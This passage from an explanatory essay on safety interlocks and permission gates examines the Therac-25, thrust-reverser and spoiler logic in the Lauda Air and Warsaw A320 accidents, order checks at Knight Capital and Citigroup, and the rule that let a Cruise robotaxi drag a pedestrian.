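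The new pulse circuit worked without the program but took its readings from the same ion chambers. No ion chamber is in the beam when the turntable is in the field-light position, so the circuit seems to offer little protection against a repeat of the second Yakima accident. This makes the separate interlock on the turntable's position important. Hospitals also asked for a fixed ion chamber with its own monitoring, and Yakima and Halifax had them installed.

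Accidents can become much more frequent when the same fault affects both a program and its interlock. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a program puts a machine into a dangerous state once in 10 years, and a separate interlock is out of order 1% of the time. An accident then happens about once in 1,000 years. Now suppose that one in ten of the program's dangerous faults also disables the interlock. The accident rate per year becomes 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 0.0109, or about one accident every 92 years. Making the interlock more reliable would hardly help, because most of these accidents come from the shared faults.

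### Hardware interlocks fail as well

Hardware safety checks can fail too. AECL's engineers found weaknesses in the Therac-25's turntable switches, where one broken connection could make the position ambiguous. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reported in *Accidental Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Bialystok* (2004) that a different accelerator overdosed five patients at a hospital in Białystok, Poland. According to the IAEA's *Accident prevention in case of radiotherapy equipment malfunction*, a fuse fault in the power supply to the beam monitor raised the dose rate while the display showed a lower value than normal. The safety interlock chain should have revealed the problem, but one of its diodes was broken.

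Engineers in functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with protective systems, assume that such failures will happen. The field's main international standard, IEC 61508, calls for either keeping the protection system separate from the control system or building the whole control system to the standard that the protection requires. Chemical plants, for example, commonly have a shutdown system with its own sensors, logic and valves. With separate systems, a broken interlock does no harm until the control system also fails.

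An interlock can still stay broken for years without anyone noticing, because normal use never requires it to act. Engineers therefore run proof tests, in which they deliberately create the forbidden condition, with nobody at risk, and check that the interlock blocks the action. If an interlock fails silently once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year, a failure goes unnoticed for about six months on average, so the interlock is broken about 1% of the time. With monthly tests, this falls to about 0.08%. If nobody ever tests it, there is an 18% chance that it has failed by the end of its tenth year. If the diode at Białystok broke before the day of the accident, a proof test could have found the fault. However, a test must exercise the part that has failed, and the Metrorail crew's test did not, because they placed the shunt at the wrong end of the circuit.

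Proof tests find worn-out or broken parts, but they are much less useful against design errors such as the counter fault, which was in the program from the day AECL installed it and which almost any test would have missed. No one can calculate a meaningful failure rate for an undiscovered error either, which is why Leveson rejects probability estimates for specific software flaws. This is a reason to keep the gate simple, whether engineers build it from relays or code. An interlock for the Therac-25's turntable has to distinguish two beam modes and four situations: electron position, X-ray position, field-light position and anywhere in between. Only two of the eight combinations should allow the beam, and a technician can try all eight in one proof test.

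## Aircraft that must know they are on the ground

The Therac-25's new interlocks could block the beam with little harm, because a patient can come back another day. But an aircraft that has just touched down uses up roughly 80 metres of runway every second, and if a gate blocks the equipment that slows it, the aircraft may run off the end.

Besides wheel brakes, airliners have two devices for slowing down after landing. Ground spoilers are panels that rise from the top of the wings and destroy their lift, so the aircraft's weight settles on its wheels and the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forward. Either device can cause a crash if it deploys in flight, so both have the precondition that the aircraft is on the ground. No instrument measures this directly, so designers choose among several proxies.

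- **Landing gear compression.** Each main leg contains a shock absorber, or strut, that shortens under load. While the wings still carry most of the weight, the strut may hardly move.
- **Wheel speed.** Wheels spin up when they meet the runway, but on a wet surface they can slide without turning.
- **Radio altitude.** An instrument times a radio signal reflected from the ground. It is accurate to within a few feet, so it cannot distinguish an aircraft that is rolling from one that is floating just above the runway.

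### A reverser that opened in the air

On 26 May 1991, Lauda Air flight 004, a Boeing 767, left Bangkok for Vienna. About 15 minutes later, as it climbed through roughly 24,700 feet, the co-pilot exclaimed that a thrust reverser had deployed. The cockpit recording ended 29 seconds after that, as the aircraft broke up, killing all 223 people on board.

On the 767, hydraulic pressure had to pass through two valves to open a reverser. The isolation valve let pressure into the system, and the directional valve determined whether the pressure opened or closed the reverser. Thailand's Aircraft Accident Investigation Committee (1993), in its *Lauda Air B767 Accident Report*, describes the switches that controlled them. Leaving out a fire switch, the conditions were:

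```
isolation valve opens      = (on ground AND reverse lever past 10°) OR reverser not fully closed
directional valve "open"   =  on ground AND reverse lever past 29°
```

The clause after "OR" belonged to a feature called auto-restow. On the older Boeing 747, reversers had sometimes crept backwards in flight until the airflow pulled them open. The 767 had sensors that detected this movement and let in pressure to push the reverser shut. Auto-restow had to work in the air, so its circuit bypassed the air/ground switch. This was safe as long as the directional valve stayed at "closed".

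An electrical fault could move that valve without going through its switches. Tests after the accident showed that contact with a live wire could put 22.6 volts on the valve's circuit for up to a second. One of the 599 valve solenoids tested needed only 8.2 volts to move. Boeing could not show how far the reverser would travel in that second. Dirt inside the valve could also send pressure the wrong way. The auto-restow sensors were out of adjustment on about 40% of the reversers that airlines checked, and this could open the isolation valve for no reason. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in *Boeing 767-300ER*, its account of the accident's lessons, wires for both valves ran in the same bundles. One damaged bundle might therefore have defeated both valves.

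The Thai committee gave the deployment of the left reverser as the probable cause of the flight 004 accident but could not say what had caused the deployment. Fire had melted the flight recorder's tape, and the directional valve was recovered nine months later, in exchange for a reward, after somebody had taken it partly apart. Investigators did establish that the reverser had opened with its engine at climb power, and they found no sign that the pilots had selected it. A warning light for the isolation valve had come on about nine minutes earlier. The pilots looked it up and read that further failures might cause the reverser to deploy in flight, but the handbook required no action.

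Before 1991, the industry believed that an aircraft could survive a false permit that let a thrust reverser deploy in flight. According to the FAA, earlier aircraft had experienced more than 100 such deployments without reported control problems, and the 767 had passed a test at low speed with the engine idling. But the 767's engines sit close to the front of the wing, and at high power the reversed air spread over the wing's upper surface. In a simulation based on wind-tunnel data, this reduced lift by about 25%. Boeing's chief 767 test pilot could save the simulated aircraft only by applying full opposite controls within four to six seconds. The engine automatically cut its power to idle, but took six to eight seconds to slow down.

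In August 1991, the FAA ordered airlines to disable the reversers on all 767s. Aircraft with the same engine type as Lauda's could use them again from October, once modifications had separated the opening and closing functions and protected the wiring. In 1994, the FAA required a third lock, called a sync lock, on these aircraft, and later extended the requirement to most other Boeing models.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

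Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320, landed at Warsaw on 14 September 1993 with 70 people on board. The exact conditions for its spoilers and reversers appear in the *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw (1994). Let L and R mean that the left and right main struts are compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each. Let WL and WR mean that the wheels on each side are turning faster than 72 knots (133 km/h). Then:

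```
spoilers   = selected AND ((L AND R) OR (WL AND WR))
reversers  = selected AND (L AND R)
```

Both were hard blocks. The wheel brakes had a separate condition, also based on wheel speed.

A storm front was crossing the airport as the aircraft arrived. Other crews had reported windshear, a sudden change in wind, so the pilots added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as their airline's manual allowed. The tower's wind reports were out of date, and by touchdown the aircraft had an 18-knot tailwind, above its 10-knot limit. The pilot landed with the right wing about 3° low to counter a crosswind. The runway was 2,800 metres long.

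| Time | Distance along runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | Right strut compresses |
| 15:33:51 | 1,028 m | 164 knots | Nose wheel touches |
| 15:33:52 | 1,113 m | 164 knots | Pilot has selected full reverse |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | Left strut compresses |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | Spoilers fully up |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | Engines at full reverse |
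| 15:34:19 | 2,783 m | 72 knots | Aircraft reaches the end of the runway |

The aircraft hit an embankment 90 metres beyond the runway and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat, who was checking the other pilot's flying, died on impact, and a passenger died in the smoke. Another 51 people had serious injuries.

The bank explains only the start of the delay. Three seconds after touchdown the aircraft was almost level, but at that speed its wings still carried most of its weight. It weighed about 58,900 kg, and the condition required at least 12,600 kg, or 21% of the total, split almost evenly between the two struts. Raising the spoilers would have destroyed the lift and pressed the aircraft onto its struts, but the condition required weight on the struts first. Wheel speed could also trigger the spoilers, but that didn't help. The Main Commission thought the tyres had probably begun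 aquaplaning at touchdown, sliding on a film of water without spinning up. Three of the four main tyres were also badly worn.

Unlike the track circuit at Fort Totten, the strut sensors correctly showed that the left strut wasn't compressed. The designers had chosen a proxy for being on the ground that an aircraft could fail to satisfy while rolling along a runway at 300 km/h.

By a rough calculation, the delay used up about 425 metres of runway. In those nine seconds the aircraft covered 755 metres and slowed by only 16 knots. At the average deceleration it achieved afterwards, it would have lost that speed in about 330 metres. The Main Commission estimated that the aircraft needed another 310 to 440 metres to stop, so prompt braking might have kept it on the runway, or very nearly. The 425-metre figure is generous, though, because it assumes that all the braking systems would have worked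 at full strength from touchdown.

The Main Commission ranked the pilots' decisions first among the causes, ahead of the aircraft's design and gaps in its manual. The pilots had landed too fast and too far along the runway, but they could still have taken off again for another attempt. The jolt from the right wheels probably convinced them that the wheels on both sides were on the ground, so they tried to brake.

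### Replacing "and" with "or"

If the reverser condition had been "L OR R", it would have been true at 15:33:48. That change would also have removed the protection against a single bad sensor in flight.

| Situation | On the ground? | L AND R | L OR R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, level landing | Yes | Correct permit | Correct permit |
| Warsaw, first nine seconds | Yes | False block | Correct permit |
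| In flight, one sensor stuck at "compressed" | No | Correct block | False permit |
| In flight, both sensors stuck at "compressed" | No | False permit | False permit |

Suppose, for illustration, that each sensor wrongly reads "compressed" on one flight in 10,000, each strut is slow to compress on one landing in 1,000, and these failures are independent. With "AND", the gate is wrongly open on one flight in 100 million and wrongly shut on about one landing in 500. With "OR", it is wrongly open on about one flight in 5,000 and wrongly shut on one landing in a million. Even with the gate wrongly open, a reverser would stay closed in flight unless somebody or something selected it, but the gate exists to guard against that selection.

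Damage to shared wiring could affect both sensors. A fast landing on a wet runway can also leave both struts extended, and then even an "OR" condition would block the reversers.

Lowering the threshold involves a similar trade-off, but a more gradual one. For example, if a strut counted as compressed at 2,000 kg, a light landing would satisfy the condition sooner. But a strut that had stuck slightly short of full extension after take-off could also satisfy it, as could a wheel that brushed the runway while the pilots were trying to climb away.

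More evidence can reduce both errors. At Warsaw, the recorded radio altitude reached zero at the moment the right strut compressed, so the condition "one strut compressed AND radio altitude below 5 feet" would have been true at once. A stuck strut sensor could not have satisfied it at 24,700 feet. The condition would still give a false permit if an aircraft with one stuck sensor bounced 3 feet into the air.

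### What changed after Warsaw

The Main Commission recommended that Airbus study a way for pilots to use the spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of the sensors. This would turn a hard block into one that pilots could override. Pilots can see the runway and feel the wheels touch, and the A320's condition did not use that evidence. But the gate is there partly to catch pilots' mistakes, and the crew at Warsaw were wrong about which wheels were down. An override would also add another circuit that could open a reverser in flight.

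Two later US rules changed the equipment and the condition instead. The FAA (1994) required airlines to replace the one-stage shock absorbers on the main landing gear of certain A320s with two-stage ones. A two-stage strut can have a softer first stage, which compresses under a lighter touch, and the effect is then much like lowering the threshold. In 1998, the FAA also required certain A320s and A321s to have a function that partly raises the ground spoilers when only one main leg is compressed. In outline, the spoilers then had two conditions:

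```
partial spoilers  = selected AND (L OR R)
full spoilers     = selected AND ((L AND R) OR (WL AND WR))
```

The rule used "OR" only for the weaker action, which should do less harm if wrongly permitted. At Warsaw, partial spoilers could have started to rise when the right strut compressed. They would have reduced lift and put more weight on the left strut, helping to satisfy the condition for full spoilers and reversers.

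### When refusing is the dangerous choice

The common rule that a gate should refuse when in doubt, which Saltzer and Schroeder recommended for computer files, works where a refusal usually causes only a delay. At Warsaw, refusal left the aircraft moving at 170 knots towards an embankment.

Designers can set the default by comparing the harm from each error. Suppose opening a reverser in flight is 100 times as bad as withholding it on the runway. Allowing it is then better once the chance that the aircraft is airborne falls below 1 in 101, or about 1%. Four seconds after touchdown at Warsaw, with one strut compressed, the nose wheel down and the radio altitude at zero, the chance was surely lower than that. The ratio also varies between landings. A late reverser does almost no harm on a long, dry runway, but the A320's condition was the same on every runway.

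It also matters whether the crew expect the refusal. In 1991, the FAA was willing to let 767s fly with their reversers disabled, and the A320 manual's landing distances assumed no reverse thrust. Pilots who know they won't have a reverser can choose a longer runway or a slower approach. The crew at Warsaw learned only after landing that their spoilers and reversers were unavailable.

A more recent incident shows a gate blocking an action that would have made the aircraft safer. On 8 April 2022, an A320 bounced while landing at Copenhagen. The captain selected reverse thrust, then changed his mind and applied power to climb away while the left main gear was off the ground. According to *Final Report A320 (CS-TNV), Copenhagen Denmark, 8 April 2022*, by the country's accident investigation board (AIB Denmark, 2024), the engine software prevented a reverser from closing without weight on the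 wheels, so the left reverser stayed open. The pilots briefly lost full control and narrowly avoided running off the runway before they climbed away and landed on one engine. Both knew that selecting reverse committed them to landing, FlightGlobal reported, but each was convinced that applying power would close the reversers.

Thrust reversers need to be closed in flight. Refusing every command keeps a closed reverser closed, but it also prevents an open one from being closed. For this reason, the 767's designers let auto-restow, which closes a reverser, work in the air. But auto-restow used the same isolation valve as the opening function and could supply the pressure to open a reverser. After the Lauda accident, Boeing kept auto-restow working in flight but gave it a separate valve.

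## Order checks in automated trading: Knight Capital and Citigroup

A share order consists of a share's name, a quantity and a price, so a gate can read exactly what is being requested without relying on a strut sensor or track circuit. But it can't determine whether anyone intended the order, because a pension fund selling a large holding and a trader who has typed an extra zero can produce identical orders. Trading firms therefore use size, price and repetition as signs of a possible mistake, and somebody has to choose a numerical limit for each.

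The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, requires this gate under Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, which it adopted in November 2010.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

US exchanges accept orders only from their members, which are brokers. Everyone else trades through a broker under its identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every such trade. By 2010, some brokers were letting fast-trading customers send orders straight to the exchange with no checks on the way, a practice known as naked access. These brokers might not know what their customers were doing, and some accepted a customer's word that it had its own checks.

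The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that explains the rule, gives the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

Under the rule, a broker must have automated checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if:

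- it would take the customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- its price or size looks wrong, either alone or combined with other recent orders, or it seems to duplicate another order
- it breaks a regulation that applies before trading, such as a halt in that share
- the customer or broker is not allowed to trade that security.

The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people. It must review all these controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. The rule requires the controls to be "reasonably designed" but contains no dollar figures, so each broker sets limits to suit its business.

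A broker needs several kinds of limit because each misses some mistakes. In another of the SEC's examples, someone who wants 2,000 shares at $2 enters an order for 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so a limit on order value can't tell them apart, but a comparison with the current market price can.

These checks must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". Only the broker may adjust the limits, and its staff must be able to monitor the checks as they run. The SEC reasoned that the broker is responsible for the trades, and that a customer who controlled the checks would in effect be policing itself. Brokers may buy the software from an exchange or another outside firm, but not from the customer or its affiliates. They must investigate whether the software works instead of relying on the maker's assurances. Customers may add tighter limits of their own.

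There is one exception. If the customer is also a registered broker and knows the final client better, the first broker may use a written contract to assign it some of the regulatory checks, such as whether that client may trade a particular share. The first broker keeps control of the financial limits and remains responsible for all the checks.

### A cap on each order and a cap on the total

Suppose a broker gives a customer a total limit of $1 million and also caps each order at $10,000. The faulty program in the SEC's example sends orders of $6,000. Each is below the cap, so a per-order check allows all 120,000. A cap of $5,000 would stop this program but not one that sent orders of $4,000. To enforce the total, the gate has to remember what it has already allowed:

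```
gate(order):
1  value = shares x price
2  if value > $10,000                -> BLOCK
3  if used + value > $1,000,000      -> BLOCK
4  used = used + value               -> ALLOW
```

After 166 orders, `used` is $996,000. The next order would raise it to $1,002,000, so line 3 blocks that order, about a sixth of a second after the fault began.

The running total must include orders that the exchange has not yet executed. If the gate counted only completed trades, and trade reports took half a second to arrive, the program could send 500 orders worth $3 million before the total changed. The SEC therefore requires brokers to count each order when they enter it. When a customer cancels an order, the gate must subtract the part that never traded, or the customer will use up the limit without owing anything. The total must also be saved across restarts, since a gate that starts again from zero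 would allow the customer another $1 million in orders.

If several servers send orders, they need to share the total, and lines 3 and 4 must run as a single step. Suppose `used` is $990,000 and two servers each check a $6,000 order at the same time. Both calculate $996,000 and allow the order, which brings the customer's total to $1,002,000.

A broker can avoid sharing a total across exchanges by dividing the limit among them. A broker with access to five exchanges could set a separate limit of $200,000 at each. The SEC permits this as long as the broker never raises one limit because another has room left. The drawback is that separate limits wrongly block a customer who wants to place $300,000 of orders on one exchange and none on the other four.

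### Knight Capital's eighth server

Knight Capital, a broker based in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how the router went wrong.

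SMARS contained an old function called Power Peg, which sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After this change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete.

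In July 2012, Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Knight's new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag (a yes/no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

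The programme started on 1 August. From about 8:01 am, one of Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending child orders without stopping. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

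In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. In 37 of the stocks, its trades made up more than half the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost over $460 million.

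### Checks on the wrong side of the router

The average trade was for about 100 shares, so a cap on individual orders would probably have allowed nearly all of them.

Knight checked for mistakes in three places: the system that received customers' orders, the one that managed them and the one that matched them internally. All three gates came before the router. The 212 parent orders were genuine, so the checks rightly let them through. The router, now the proposer, then created millions of child orders that nobody had requested, with no adequate check between it and the exchanges.

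The SEC suggested comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A simple version caps the total shares sent for each parent order. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router sends them in lots of 100, the gate blocks the eleventh lot. Power Peg's counter had once done much the same job, but it was part of the router's code, and a change to that code disabled it. A gate separate from the router would have kept its own count despite that change.

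Knight had other limits, but none could stop these orders. A price limit of 9.5% above or below the market did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. The account where the unwanted shares began to accumulate had a limit of $2 million, but exceeding it triggered no automatic response. Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades were made. It did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the position growing at the opening but could not quickly tell where it came from, and they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a system. Another part of Knight's software had recorded that the parent orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

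The Market Access Rule had been in force for a year, and Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied. They did this mostly by listing the existing checks and confirming that each worked as intended, a method that cannot reveal missing checks. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks lost nearly $7.5 million by mistakenly using test data to quote live prices. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send erroneous orders.

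Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading loss was much larger than the penalty and was probably the stronger warning to other firms.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to hedge a client's trade. The order screen had two boxes for the size, one for the dollar value and one for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the box for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a $444 billion "basket" of orders in 349 stocks.

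According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader checked the total in a field that should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price and the field showed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and continued. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
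|---|---|---|
| Hard blocks stopped them at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| The electronic trading system did not accept them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began trading, then automatic controls suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They were still active when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

The trading algorithm was designed to spread the sales over the rest of the day, which helps explain why it had sold only $1.4 billion when the trader cancelled the order 14 minutes after it started. Even so, an index of European shares fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. Citigroup lost $48 million.

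At order entry, hard blocks capped each order at $2 billion and 200 million shares, but nothing capped the whole basket. The $2 billion cap alone would have allowed a 349-stock basket worth up to $698 billion. If the $444 billion had been spread evenly, each order would have been worth about $1.27 billion, and the $2 billion cap would have blocked none of them.

Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013. By 2022 its limit was $4 billion, and the same block in London would have stopped the whole basket. London also had a hard block on orders larger than 95% of a share's average daily trading volume, but it covered only orders that bypassed the algorithm. The FCA found that this block, too, would have stopped the whole basket if it had applied to both routes. This was a failure of complete mediation, because the firm had already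 built the gate it needed but did not apply it to every order.

### Dismissing 711 warnings

The remaining protection at order entry came from soft blocks. A pop-up box listed 711 warnings, of which the trader could see 18 without scrolling. According to the 2024 *Final Notice* from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises large financial firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could either cancel everything or override all the soft warnings at once, and overrode them without reading the full list. A second box then showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

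One soft block covered any basket worth more than $100 million. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing price data, showed only that the system could not find the basket's value. A fail-closed design would have rejected a basket it couldn't value.

The trader made an obvious mistake, but Citigroup had given its traders little reason to take these warnings seriously. In August 2020, the firm's internal auditors reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. After a smaller incident that November, a trader said that a similar pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits. Approval prompts for coding agents carry a similar risk, because people who see too many stop reading them.

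The staff who were supposed to monitor trading did not catch the error either. The team responsible was on leave, and the desk covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As share prices fell, that desk called colleagues and checked the news to find out why. A second monitoring team's software filtered out most of the alerts, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the orders. The trader had found the mistake alone after noticing a strange figure on a risk screen.

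The FCA fined Citigroup £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, both after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA's action was its first enforcement under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls before the incident. The PRA reported that Citigroup had since fixed most of the weaknesses its own reviews had identified and intended to fix the rest by the end of 2025.

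Within two weeks of the incident, Citigroup gave the London desk a $4 billion hard block on baskets, extended the daily-volume block to orders that used the algorithm, and cut the cap on each order from $2 billion to $250 million. The basket limit is still about 69 times the $58 million the trader meant to sell. It would not stop someone who typed $580 million instead, and the firm would again be relying mainly on soft blocks. A much lower limit would catch more mistakes but would also block large baskets that clients wanted.

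### The firms' case against tight limits

The SEC received 47 comment letters on its proposed rule. Nearly all supported the aim, but many firms objected to particular requirements.

Some firms worried about delay. One commenter argued that making customers' orders pass through an independent risk system "could destroy the business model" for certain brokers and options traders. The SEC allowed brokers to use outside technology, including checks run by the exchanges. It kept the independence requirement because it considered it too risky to let customers or other third parties control the checks.

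Other firms objected to counting orders before they traded, because strategies that place many orders and cancel most of them would quickly use up a limit if each order counted in full. The SEC accepted part of this argument and let brokers discount open orders according to how likely they are to trade. If 5% of orders usually trade, a $6,000 order counts as $300, and a $1 million limit allows 3,333 open orders instead of 166. But if a sudden price movement causes all of them to trade, the customer's exposure is almost $20 million. Brokers must keep checking their models' accuracy, but a model that has been accurate for months can still fail in a crash.

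Firms also pointed out that a customer may send two identical orders on purpose. The SEC replied that brokers could tailor their duplicate checks to each customer's usual trading.

Several commenters thought the rule should focus on naked access because they considered ordinary brokerage less risky. The SEC disagreed because typing errors and software faults can occur in any kind of trading. Knight's losses support the SEC's position, because the customer orders were ordinary and the fault was in the broker's own router.

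Some also worried that every broker in a chain would have to repeat the same checks, but the SEC said that the rule does not require more than one layer. Using one layer saves time and money, but removing a second can be dangerous. In early 2021, Citigroup's equities business asked its technology team to switch off some checks in its final router because an earlier system already performed them. According to the PRA, a software bug caused this change to also switch off the router's check for duplicate child orders. That May, the router began sending about 600 orders a second in a single stock. The exchange noticed the problem, and the router had generated 1,066,493 orders by the time Citigroup's staff stopped it. Citigroup's own monitoring had raised no alarm because the alarm depended on the disabled duplicate check.

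Limits that suit normal trading can cause many false blocks in a crisis. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a share once its price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made large price movements common, the firm raised this threshold to 15%. The change was reasonable at the time, but nobody reviewed it for more than two years. During the 2022 incident, the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more, and criticised both the 15% level and the lack of review.

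The people a limit restrains may also be able to change it. The PRA found that in another Citigroup system, which quoted prices to clients, traders changed the maximum trade size about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval. Of those changes, 31 raised the limit. The traders did not know they needed approval, and the software evidently let them make the changes without it.

False blocks in trading are usually less harmful than false permits. If a hard block had stopped Citigroup's basket, the client's trade would have remained unhedged for the few minutes it took to re-enter the order. But some messages must get through even after a customer or firm has reached its limit. Cancelling an order reduces exposure, so a gate should always allow it. Selling shares bought by mistake also reduces exposure, but the four-line gate above would treat the sale as new business and block it.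 To allow the sale, the gate would need an accurate record of what the firm already owns, and Knight's staff did not have one that morning.

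## A driverless car's pull-over manoeuvre after a collision

A trading gate can read an order's price and size exactly, but a driverless car's software has to estimate what is on the street around it. The software uses data from cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and parts of it are usually models trained on examples instead of written as rules. A fixed rule can still determine what the car may do next, but it has to rely on those estimates. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a rule of this kind allowed a car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), to pull over with an injured woman trapped underneath it.

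### The collision at Fifth and Market

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car, which had nobody on board, set off from a traffic light alongside a Nissan with a human driver. A pedestrian was crossing the far side of the junction against the signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking, threw her into the Cruise car's path, and left the scene.

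Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to establish what its car had done. The times below come from Exponent's analysis, which Cruise (2024) published with parts blacked out.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | The software classifies her correctly as a pedestrian for the last time |
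| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer right, at 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, having dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph |

Opinions differ on whether the car could have avoided hitting her. Exponent calculated that it would have missed her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before the impact, but judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, by the safety engineer Koopman (2024), puts more weight on what happened earlier. The car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because its prediction model indicated that she would be clear in time. The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were also consistent with a collision between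 them, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's own path.

There is no such disagreement about the dragging. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

### How the rule allowed the car to move

Cruise designed its cars to respond to a collision either by staying where they were or by pulling over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, the choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Reduced to the parts that mattered that night, the rule was roughly this:

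```
after hitting a person:
1  if the impact was at the front             -> STAY STOPPED
2  if already stopped in the outermost lane   -> STAY STOPPED
3  otherwise                                  -> PULL OVER
```

The precondition for moving was that nobody was under or in front of the car. The rule used the location of the impact as a proxy for this, presumably because a person struck by the side of a car usually ends up beside it.

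| Input to the rule | Recorded by the software | True situation |
|---|---|---|
| Object struck | Not a motor vehicle, so treated as a person | A person |
| Location of impact | Side | Front |
| Stopping place | Not yet in the outermost lane | Already there |

The collision software used tracking data from just before the impact to locate it. By then the pedestrian was so low and so close that the car's own body hid most of her from the lidar. Only one raised leg was in view, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her at the car's side. The car's stored map also had the wrong label for the edge of the lane. If either the impact location or the map label had been right, the car would have stayed where it was.

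The software also failed to recognise her as a pedestrian in the last moments, but this had no effect on the rule because Cruise had decided that, after a collision, the car should treat anything other than a motor vehicle as a person. The designers had no similar precaution for an uncertain impact location.

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. Its report describes Cruise's prediction model as deep learning, but the published version redacts most of the description of how the car detected and tracked objects. It is therefore unclear whether a learned model or ordinary code produced the estimate that the pedestrian was at the side of the car. The rule would have produced the same result in either case.

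A camera on the left side also showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because her body resisted its motion, causing one rear wheel to turn at a different speed from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. This check used wheel-speed sensors and did not depend on recognising a person. Had the car not stopped, Koopman notes, it might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

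### The recall and what followed

Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its driverless systems on 7 November 2023. According to the recall report, the car could wrongly pull over if a pedestrian was lying low in its path. The report also says the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated collision software, but doesn't explain how the update changes the decision. NHTSA was already investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

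Cruise's handling of regulators did it more immediate damage. A review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise published with Exponent's, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play the full video but did not mention the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

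### Simplex: a simple controller in reserve

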